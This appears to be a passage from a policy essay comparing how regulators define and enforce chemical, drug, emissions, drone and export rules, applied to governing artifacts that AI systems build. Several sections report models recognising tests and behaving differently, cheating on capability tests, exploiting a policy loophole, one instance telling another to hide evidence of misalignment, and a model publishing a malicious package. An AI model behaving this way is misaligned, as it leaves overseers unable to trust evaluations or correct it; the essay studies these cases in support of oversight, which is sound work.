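The chemical industry opposes a blanket ban on PFAS. According to UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow regulation of persistent chemicals*, an industry association argues that some PFAS are essential to certain industrial processes and that regulators should ban only those with a proven, uncontrolled risk. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that drug makers have warned that companies would move production out of Europe unless medicines got clear and lasting exemptions.

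The association is right that a group rule covers some substances that may do little harm in a particular use. But requiring proof for each compound would leave most PFAS unrestricted for decades, whether or not they were dangerous, because hardly anyone is producing the proof. The objection is much stronger when it concerns uses, because some uses, such as pizza boxes, are unnecessary, while a hospital may have no substitute for a fluorinated part in a medical device.

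The committees eventually drew a similar distinction. On November 19, 2026, SEAC adopted its final opinion, which supports banning PFAS as a group, with exemptions for uses where the costs of a ban to society would outweigh its benefits. According to *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, most uses would have to end within 18 months, and some within six and a half or thirteen and a half years. SEAC said that other uses might also deserve exemptions, but it lacked the data to specify them.

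Grouping therefore removed the need to assess each chemical, but regulators still had to assess a long list of uses. The first consultation drew more than 5,600 comments, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. Regulators never evaluated eight sectors in detail, including printing, machinery and military applications. SEAC recommended exempting every use in those sectors until somebody can decide whether a ban would be proportionate, so PFAS would stay in use there by default.

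ECHA's evaluation of the proposed PFAS ban took almost five and a half years from the first formal notice in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. That is slightly longer than the average for a restriction on one PFAS, but this ban covers thousands. If it takes effect in roughly this form, the evaluation will have taken far less time per substance. The European Commission still has to draft the legal text, which Boursorama expects in early 2027, and the member states have to vote on it. With an 18-month transition, even the first bans are unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028.

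Waiting for one large rule can also delay smaller ones. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody had started a new EU restriction procedure for any PFAS since the group proposal, although some member states had introduced stricter national rules.

Enforcement will also take resources. A third of EU countries told the auditors that they had made no targeted checks on existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025, and some blamed limited laboratory capacity. A broad category makes it easy to tell which chemicals are covered, but inspectors still have to find out whether a jacket or frying pan contains them.

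The PFAS case also suggests that category rules can take a lot of work to establish. The structural definition is easy to apply once regulators have adopted it, but most of the work came earlier, in deciding whether the category was justified and which exceptions it needed. This is broadly consistent with Kaplow's account of rules and standards. Similarly, an AI company that bans its system from publishing software outside the company will find the ban easy to apply, but may spend months deciding what to do about teams whose job is to publish software.

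### Sorting company AI systems into risk classes

The EU's AI Act tests how well people can sort AI systems by risk. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, so a company has to classify a system before it knows which duties apply. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in company functions such as human resources, using the drafts of the Act then under negotiation (*AI Act*, 2023).

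| Result | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The high-risk share of the sample would be 18 percent if every unclear system turned out to be low-risk, and 58 percent if they all turned out to be high-risk. A company with similar systems couldn't have said how many of them the Act's main duties would apply to. It could also have to pay for legal advice on each unclear system, even if no duties applied.

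The result is less damaging to risk rules than it looks, because the Act assigns many systems to its risk levels by listing areas of use, such as employment and critical infrastructure. appliedAI found unclear cases in both areas and in law enforcement. For example, someone classifying a program that schedules maintenance at a power station has to decide whether it counts as a safety component, which depends largely on what that category means. Vague categories can therefore take a lot of work to apply too. By contrast, checking whether a script has administrator credentials doesn't require a lawyer.

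The study's sample was not meant to represent all companies, and the final Act differs from the drafts. For instance, the final version lets a provider argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This should exempt some harmless systems, but companies must also decide whether the exception applies.

The Commission has been slow to settle these questions. The Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2, 2026, but in May it was still consulting on a draft, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). The draft contained general principles and a list of examples that the Commission did not claim was complete.

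*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studies how industrial practitioners apply the Act's risk classes. It describes the task as complex because it requires legal, technical and domain-specific expertise, and notes that little empirical research exists on how people do it. Few engineers have all three kinds of expertise, and most people whose AI system writes them a script would not have all three either.

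A useful test of an inheritance rule would measure how often two assessors independently reach the same answer. Simple agreement can be misleading when nearly all artifacts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each look at 1,000 artifacts and flag 50 as dangerous, but only 10 artifacts are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on the 910 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 92 percent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

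kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer flagged 5 percent at random, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A company that reported only the 92 percent would hide how little its reviewers agree on what is dangerous. The appliedAI study does not report kappa because it counts unclear cases rather than disagreements between independent assessors.

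Software can help classify large numbers of cases. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified the highest-risk AI use of 628 German start-ups by combining legal expertise with a large language model. This is nearly six times as many cases as in the 2023 study, though the counts are not directly comparable because the newer study considered only one use per start-up. People still had to check the results, which would be difficult if an AI system made hundreds of artifacts a day.

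### Assessment at the speed of an agent

An agent that made 100 artifacts an hour without stopping would make about 3 million in the three and a half years that the EPA has for one risk evaluation. The rate is invented, but even at one artifact an hour the agent would make more than 30,000 in that time, too many for any procedure that resembles a chemical review.

The number of reviewers a company needs on duty at any time is

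reviewers = artifacts per hour × share needing review × hours per review

If AI systems create 100 artifacts an hour and each review takes half an hour, a company needs 50 reviewers to check everything. If an automatic check clears 95 percent of the artifacts, it needs 2.5. With only two, the backlog grows by one artifact every hour, and a steady shortage matters more than how long any single review takes. The company then has to choose between delaying the work and letting artifacts run while they wait for review, as Congress let the 62,000 existing chemicals stay in use in 1976.

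Automated assessment is therefore the only realistic way to apply a risk rule to every artifact. It works best for facts that software can read, such as permissions, but it can't reliably judge whether a newly trained model would resist shutdown. A company would therefore still need a presumption and some human assessors for models.

Software is in some ways cheaper to assess than chemicals. Testing whether a chemical causes cancer in animals can take two years, while a company can often run a script hundreds of times in a sealed test environment within minutes. Logs can also show exactly which files the script opened, whereas regulators often have to estimate how much of a chemical people have absorbed.

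Assessing an AI system's creations can also cost more per use than assessing a chemical. A chemical is the same substance whichever factory makes it, so one evaluation can apply to millions of tonnes over decades. But an agent may write a script for one task and never use it again, so the company would pay for an assessment that applies to a single use. The company could spread the cost by assessing reusable templates. For example, it could assess one template for scripts that work inside a single folder, block them from reaching anything else, and let its AI system fill in the details without a new review. Each script would still need a quick check that the block was in place, because approving a template gives little protection if the system can change the permissions afterwards.

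## How each rule is evaded

Any rule about artifacts gives builders a reason to make ones it doesn't cover. If trained models need safeguards and scripts don't, a builder who wants to skip the safeguards, or just to finish sooner, will look for a way to do the job with a script. In Hudson's construction, the penalty deters the system from building the listed network, so it builds the unlisted restart script instead.

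Builders can evade category rules by making the closest thing that isn't on the list, changing the label, or splitting one thing into parts that are each exempt. Risk rules have no list to avoid, so evasion happens through the risk measurement. An artifact can behave better under test than in use, or its builder can design it to score just below the threshold. Regulators of chemicals, drugs, cars and drones have dealt with most of these problems for years.

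### Bisphenol A and its replacement

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA), an industrial chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen, in hard plastics, food can linings and the coating on till receipts. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and from receipt paper in January 2020. Both bans named BPA, so many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which has a very similar structure and does the same job. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, found that paper makers used more and more BPS as the receipt paper ban approached.

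Rochester and Bolden's *Bisphenol S and F* (2015) had already reviewed 32 studies of BPS and another substitute, mostly laboratory tests on cells. On average, BPS was about a third as potent as BPA at mimicking oestrogen, and the review concluded that both substitutes were broadly as hormonally active as BPA. In January 2023, three years after the receipt ban, ECHA added BPS to its Candidate List as toxic to reproduction and disruptive to hormones.

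This could have happened without any dishonesty. A chemist looking for a substitute wants a molecule that behaves like the original in the product, and it may well do so in the body too. The same problem is likely with AI-made artifacts. Whatever replaces a subagent has to do the same job, so it will usually need the same access, and access is the best-supported predictor of harm.

The EU's next rule on food packaging, adopted in December 2024, covers bisphenols as a family but bans only BPA and those that EU law already classifies as seriously hazardous. This combined rule covers BPS, but a manufacturer can still switch to a bisphenol that nobody has classified. The group restriction on PFAS would close that gap by covering every PFAS, whether or not anyone has assessed it.

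### Drugs designed to fall outside the list

When a government bans a synthetic drug, makers alter the molecule slightly to get around the ban and sell the new version, which is legal until the government bans it too. By the end of 2024, the EU's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances. Some sellers also relabelled their products as bath salts or plant food and marked them "not for human consumption".

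In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) responded by temporarily banning a whole group, *fentanyl-related substances*. A compound belongs to the group if its structure differs from that of the opioid fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of chemical change. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. Prosecutors could already use a 1986 law against drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones, but they had to prove the similarity again in each trial. Under the group definition, they usually only have to identify the molecule.

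The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encountered about 90 percent fewer of these substances in the two years after the order than in the two years before. China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs as a class probably contributed to the drop. But US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 70,000 in 2021, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which was already on the list. Nitazenes, an opioid family with a different structure, also became more common after 2019. The group ban seems to have reduced one kind of substitution without reducing overall harm.

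A definition by structure also covers substances that do nothing. In 1985, the DEA used an emergency order to list two close relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl. Both turned out to be essentially inactive. The order lapsed in 1986, but the DEA didn't delete them from its published list until 2010. Early federal testing of the newer group found that some members had little or no opioid activity and that at least one might block opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Comer and colleagues (2021) warned in *Potential unintended consequences of class-wide drug scheduling based on chemical structure* that the ban could hold up research on treatments. The Biden administration had proposed a quick procedure for removing harmless compounds, but the 2025 law doesn't include one.

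The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect. It bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Because this definition includes coffee and beer, the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. A chemist can escape the definition by altering a molecule only if the new one has no such effect, and few people would buy a drug without it.

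Proving that a substance is psychoactive is harder. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned in 2015 that only human experience can show this definitively. Prosecutors cannot realistically run trials on people, so they rely on laboratory tests of how a substance acts on receptors. In August 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because of a dispute over whether it counted as an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year that the defendants could not rely on the exemption, and in 2023 the government added the gas to its ordinary list of controlled drugs.

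The Home Office's 2018 review found that open sale had largely ended. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and use had fallen among the general population, but street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners.

| | Group defined by structure | Definition by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Example | US ban on fentanyl-related substances | UK Psychoactive Substances Act |
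| What a prosecutor must show | That the molecule fits the description | That the substance affects the mind and is not exempt |
| Main error | Covers inactive compounds | Cases fail for lack of proof |
| Remaining way out | A different chemical family | A dispute over the effect or an exemption |
| Possible equivalent for AI-made artifacts | Any program that runs a model's replies as commands | Anything that can undo an operator's decision |

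The last row suggests that a company should use both definitions. The structural definition would cover the thirty-line script that behaves like an agent and some harmless scripts, and software could apply it in seconds. The effect-based definition would cover the restart script, which contains no model, but someone would have to test what the script does.

### Splitting one thing into exempt parts

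American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who wants to avoid a report on $27,000 can make three deposits of $9,000. To prevent this, the law requires banks to add together the transactions they know one person has made in a day. It also makes it a crime to divide a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is legal.

Applying a threshold to the combined total requires no evidence of motive. California and Illinois do this when they count the compute from every stage of training, and a company can do it by limiting the combined access of everything its AI system makes during a task. This works only if the company can tell which parts belong together. Making it an offence to split deposits to evade the rule covers cases that the total misses, such as deposits made on different days, but a prosecutor has to prove why the person split the money.

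### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when a test was under way and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

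The discovery came from testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and commissioned West Virginia University to check. The university's engineers drove three cars fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still emitted too much.

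A car can also do well on an emissions test without software that recognises the test. In 2014, the same research group reported that 15 new diesel models, when driven on the road, emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Engineers who know exactly how a test will run can make an engine clean under those conditions and pay less attention to others. From 2017, the EU added road tests to its laboratory tests, which makes it harder to design for one known routine.

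For AI-made artifacts, the equivalent of a road test is a record of what the artifact does in normal use. If a script stays inside its folder during approval but opens other folders a month later, the logs will show it. However, this catches the problem only after the artifact is in use, which is too late for a model that someone has already copied elsewhere.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

In the United States, hobbyists must register drones that weigh 250 grams or more. In 2019, the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams and had the figure printed on its side. Japan's limit was then 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery.

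The 250-gram limit came from an estimate of how much damage a falling drone could do. A 2015 task force assumed that a small drone would hit the ground at about 25 metres per second, so its energy on impact would be

½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 0.25 kg × (25 m/s)² ≈ 78 joules

The task force considered about 80 joules an acceptable limit. A 249-gram drone has 0.4 percent less energy than a 250-gram one, which makes no practical difference. But if DJI would otherwise have sold a 400-gram drone, the 250-gram limit made people underneath safer. Designing just below a threshold is a serious problem only if the builder can lower the measurement without reducing the danger.

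Weight is a fairly good measure of the danger from a falling drone but a poor measure of the risk to privacy, since a 249-gram drone can carry a good camera. The EU therefore also requires operators of most camera drones under 250 grams to register. Japan lowered its weight limit to 100 grams in 2022, and the UK did the same in January 2026.

Training compute is a weaker measure of danger than weight, because a developer can stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP and still make a more capable and dangerous model by using better data or a better training method.

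Regulators can look for signs that builders are designing to a threshold. Suppose 100 artifacts score close to the threshold, 90 just below it and 10 just above. If the threshold had no influence, about 50 would fall on each side, with a standard deviation of 5, so 90 is far too many to be chance. Regulators can't tell from this pattern which of the 90 are dangerous or whether their builders did anything wrong, but they can use it to decide where to take a second measurement.

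### Models that recognise tests

Language models can learn to recognise a test as a by-product of training, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that signs that a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such awareness in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later.

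Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models can recognise a test when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the user had a genuine need. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

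Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because asking the question may lead a model to look for clues it would otherwise ignore. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The ratings also depend on which model wrote the transcript, which explained about 11 percent of their variation. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as closer to real use.

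Researchers can also look inside a model without asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six open models studied, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present in that activity, but not that the models use it.

The distinction matters because recognising a test does no damage to the result unless the model also behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises a share *d* of tests and, in a share *b* of those, avoids misbehaviour it would otherwise have shown:

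measured misbehaviour = true misbehaviour × (1 − *d* × *b*)

If the true rate is 20 percent and the model recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate is 2 percent when the model changes its behaviour in every test it recognises and about 18 percent when it does so in one in ten of them.

Estimates of *b* are scarce, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed hints of test awareness and tended to reason about how its answers would be graded, but that both appeared to affect its behaviour only modestly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios after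 Anthropic altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness. The same paper found that models rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but it calls its count a lower bound because a model can notice a test without writing that it has.

### Three scores for one model

A model can also distort a capability test by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up.

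| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A company that required extra safeguards above 40 hours would exempt the model under METR's usual method and cover it under the other two. The right method depends partly on what the company wants to measure. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut has failed the task as set, but it has also shown an ability that matters to someone worried about control.

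This kind of cheating raises a score, whereas a builder trying to stay under a risk threshold would want a lower one. In both cases, the score no longer measures what the rule is meant to regulate. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to review and approve its post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough to be detected. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern makes a later result from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but OpenAI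 acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment results show, and says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the system chooses what to build

Paper makers took years to replace BPA with BPS, and regulators eventually caught up. An AI system that has to follow an inheritance rule may also choose the design of each artifact, and it can consider many designs before it makes one. Suppose each possible design has a 2 percent chance of falling outside the company's list by accident. With *n* designs, the chance that at least one is exempt is

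1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For five designs, this is about 10 percent, and for 200 it is about 98 percent. If exempt designs also finish sooner, a system that picks the fastest design will tend to pick exempt ones, even if it never considers the list. Training that rewards quick results could reinforce this tendency.

Repeated attempts weaken measurements in a similar way. If each version of a dangerous artifact has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, and the system can submit 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and treating earlier failures as evidence against the next version. It can also keep some checks secret and run them at random, so the system can't design for them.

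A combined rule is harder to evade by accident. If 2 percent of random designs fall outside the list and 5 percent get past a permissions scan, 0.1 percent escape both. With 200 designs, the chance that at least one escapes is then about 18 percent, compared with 98 percent under the list alone. This assumes that the two chances are independent, which is optimistic because the list and the scan may both miss an unusual design. The exemption for low-risk artifacts gives a system another way to evade the rule, because a listed model becomes exempt if it does well enough on the risk test.

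These calculations assume evasion happens by chance, but a capable system might also evade a rule deliberately, possibly with the help of its own helpers. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A company therefore can't safely rely on one instance's report about an artifact another instance made, particularly if both run on the same model.

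### Whether a duty to keep to the purpose helps

A company could also require its AI system to follow both the wording and the purpose of the inheritance rule. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a general duty like this under the heading "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions". The model must consider the intent and context behind an instruction, and no user or developer can override this duty. But the model should never use a broad purpose as a reason to pursue goals that its instructions don't state or logically require.

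A customer-service test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 provides some evidence that stating a rule's purpose helps prevent evasion. In the test, an airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy bookings. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) reports that the model upgraded the customer to a different cabin, then changed the flights. It followed every rule as written but defeated what the test's designers took to be the policy's purpose. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting that the behaviour emerged without any instruction to look for loopholes. It disappeared when the policy said that the aim was to prevent any path to a change, not just a direct one.

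An inheritance rule could state its aim in the same way, for example that nothing the system makes may leave operators less able to stop or correct its work. The system would then have a reason to add a stop marker to the restart script even though scripts aren't on the list. Stating the aim takes almost no effort, and it covers substitutes nobody has thought of yet.

One airline policy is limited evidence, however, and the model had no stake in the outcome. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures more broadly how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short prompts and GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking itself, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts cover simple everyday conversations and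 leave out agents and attempts to trick the model, which are the cases that matter most for inheritance.

A purpose is also open to the kind of "logical pressure" that thezvi warned about. A system that is allowed to consult the purpose could decide that a listed artifact doesn't need safeguards, and the company would lose the main benefit of having a list. The system should therefore be allowed to use the purpose only to add safeguards to an unlisted artifact, never to remove them from a listed one.

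A similar duty could help with tests. OpenAI tells its models to act as if their actions have real effects, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. A model that followed this instruction would have no reason to behave differently under test. It also wouldn't publish a malicious package after convincing itself that the internet was fake, as Mythos 5 did. But testing can't confirm that a model follows the instruction, because a model that behaved well only in tests would also pass.

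Enforcing a rule about purpose also requires finding out why the system chose a design, just as a prosecutor must show why somebody split a deposit. The best evidence is usually the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR credits OpenAI for not training models against this reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide their intentions.

Developers also send mixed signals about loopholes. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 described the airline workaround as "insightful (and legitimate)", and many customers would agree. A model that learns to value such solutions may need an explicit instruction not to look for them in safety requirements.

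## How much ordinary automation each rule catches

Closing a loophole usually means widening a rule, which then covers more harmless artifacts. A company might tolerate that if its AI system made ten artifacts a week, but AI systems now make so many routine ones that even a rule with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. By August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. OpenAI (2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays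 for every human workday by mid-August. None of these figures counts artifacts, but 30,000 agents would produce about 100,000 artifacts a day if each made three or four.

### Twenty dangerous artifacts in 100,000

Suppose a company's AI systems make 100,000 artifacts a day and 20 of them are dangerous. A category rule that covers models and agents flags 1,000 artifacts, including 12 of the dangerous ones. A risk test flags 95 percent of dangerous artifacts (its *sensitivity*) and 1 percent of harmless ones (its *false positive rate*). It therefore flags 19 of the 20 dangerous artifacts and about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones. The test classifies about 99 percent of all artifacts correctly, but about 98 percent of those it flags are harmless.

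The reason is that harmless artifacts are so much more common. If *b* is the share of artifacts that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are genuine = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

All these numbers are invented, so they are worth changing. The table gives daily averages, assuming a person spends half an hour on each flagged artifact.

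| Design | Flagged | Dangerous artifacts caught | Missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of models and agents | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 500 |
| Risk test on everything (95% sensitivity, 1% false positives) | 1,019 | 19 | 1 | 509 |
| Same test with 0.1% false positives | 119 | 19 | 1 | 59 |
| Same test with 5% false positives | 5,018 | 19 | 1 | 2,509 |
| Test with 60% sensitivity and 1% false positives | 1,012 | 12 | 8 | 506 |
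| Original test on models and agents only | 21 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 11 |
| All models and agents, plus anything else the original test flags | 1,998 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 999 |

The list and the original test need almost the same amount of review, and the test misses far fewer dangerous artifacts. But a test that catches only 60 percent of them does no better than the list. Testing only models and agents cuts review to 11 hours, but every dangerous script gets through. Reviewing all models and agents as well as everything the test flags takes nearly 500 more hours a day than using the test alone and catches, on average, 0.6 more dangerous artifacts. The company might still choose this if it suspected that its AI system could recognise the test.

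For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.019 percent, or one harmless artifact in 5,300. To be 95 percent confident that a test was that accurate, the company would need to run it on about 15,800 harmless artifacts with no false alarms. Sensitivity is harder to check, because the company needs artifacts it knows to be dangerous. Anthropic ran a similar check for bugs and found that an automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A test with that sensitivity would catch about 7 of the 20 dangerous artifacts, though finding bugs is a different task from finding dangerous artifacts.

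Anthropic's monitoring software checks every agent action before it happens. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint, which is roughly 21,000 blocks. A second system looks at transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, so people see at most about one transcript in a million through this route. Neither article gives the share of blocked decisions that were really dangerous, so the false positive rate can't be calculated from these counts.

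### Export controls on intrusion software

Cybersecurity has a well-documented case of a category that covered too much. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods should have export controls. In December 2013, its members added tools related to "intrusion software" to the control list. They were targeting surveillance software known as spyware or "state trojans", according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

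Under the definition, intrusion software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that it carried out instructions from outside. This described spyware quite well, but it also described a program that a bank's security team writes to test whether an attacker could get past the bank's antivirus software. The two differ in who runs the program and with whose permission, and the main definition covered neither. A note excluded some ordinary tools, including debuggers and software for tracking lost equipment.

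The controls applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone did not need an export licence. This exclusion did little for security researchers, because their work is largely developing such techniques and explaining them.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the American version in May 2015, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It explicitly included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything that supported zero-day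 exploits, which are attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker. *Commerce Department Proposes Expansive New Rule on Cybersecurity Items* (2015) notes that some of the products covered were then at the lowest level of export control.

The bureau estimated that an ordinary licence application takes 58 minutes, not counting the new technical questions. It didn't know how many applications companies would have to make, and wrote that the rule's impact was "unknown to BIS".

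Researchers and companies objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that its wording was too broad and vague, and that its published FAQ fixed neither problem. The digital rights group EFF (2015) argued that the bureau had gone much further than the UK. British controls did not affect fuzzing (feeding a program unusual input to find bugs), jailbreaking or vulnerability reporting, but a reader could take the American text to cover all three. Steptoe, a law firm, called the potential burden on companies prohibitive.

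The most serious objection, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) attributed to experts, was that the rule would stifle the international research and exchange of technology that defenders need against new threats. If someone in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software and has to wait for a licence before sending the details, attackers have more time to find it. False positives can therefore waste time and also add to the harm that a rule is supposed to reduce.

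These predictions came from people with a stake in the outcome, and the rule never took effect, so nobody could measure how much legitimate work it would have stopped. After receiving more than 250 comments, the bureau dropped the proposal, and the US government returned to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017, the members replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which fits spyware better. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and software that only installs authorised updates. The United States adopted controls on this basis in an interim rule of October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

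Covering the right products didn't guarantee tight control of their export either. Italy applied the controls to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, but gave it a broad export licence, which it withdrew only in 2016.

An AI company would repeat the original mistake if it covered every script that can get past a security control, because its own security team may ask for many such scripts. It could exempt scripts for authorised tests, much as the 2017 changes exempted vulnerability disclosure. But Mythos 5 published its malicious package during a test, so the exemption should also require that the script cannot reach anything outside the test.

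### Leaving out spreadsheets and calculators

Lawmakers can instead keep a broad definition and say which ordinary software it leaves out. The European Commission did this in its February 2025 guidelines on "AI systems" under the AI Act. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Commission leaves out several kinds of software that do this only in a limited way:

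- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or using an ordinary spreadsheet
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates moves by rules its programmers wrote
- simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average
- established methods of mathematical optimisation, where the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression

The last exclusion shows why it is hard to sort software by technique. A spam classifier built with logistic regression might fall outside the definition, while one that does the same job with a small neural network might fall inside it. The Commission warns against treating its examples as a complete list.

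A recital in the Act also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". If an AI system writes the script that renames files, no natural person has defined the rules, even if a programmer would have written an identical script. The script almost certainly still falls outside the Act, because it infers nothing. But an inheritance rule that borrowed this wording would not exempt any of the AI-written scripts it was meant to spare.

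California's privacy regulator classifies software by how it is used. Its regulations on *automated decision-making technology*, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define it as technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They exclude tools such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters, provided that these do not replace human decision-making. A spreadsheet that adds up managers' ratings of their staff would normally be exempt, but the exemption would not cover one whose formula determines who is dismissed without anyone considering the result.

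The condition determines nearly all of what is exempt, because a calculator that replaces nobody's decision was already outside the definition. The list still saves time for anyone checking whether a spellchecker counts. An inheritance rule could likewise exempt scripts, provided they cannot start machines, change permissions or publish anything. This would exempt the renaming script and cover the restart script, and software could check the condition.

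### When a spreadsheet is a model

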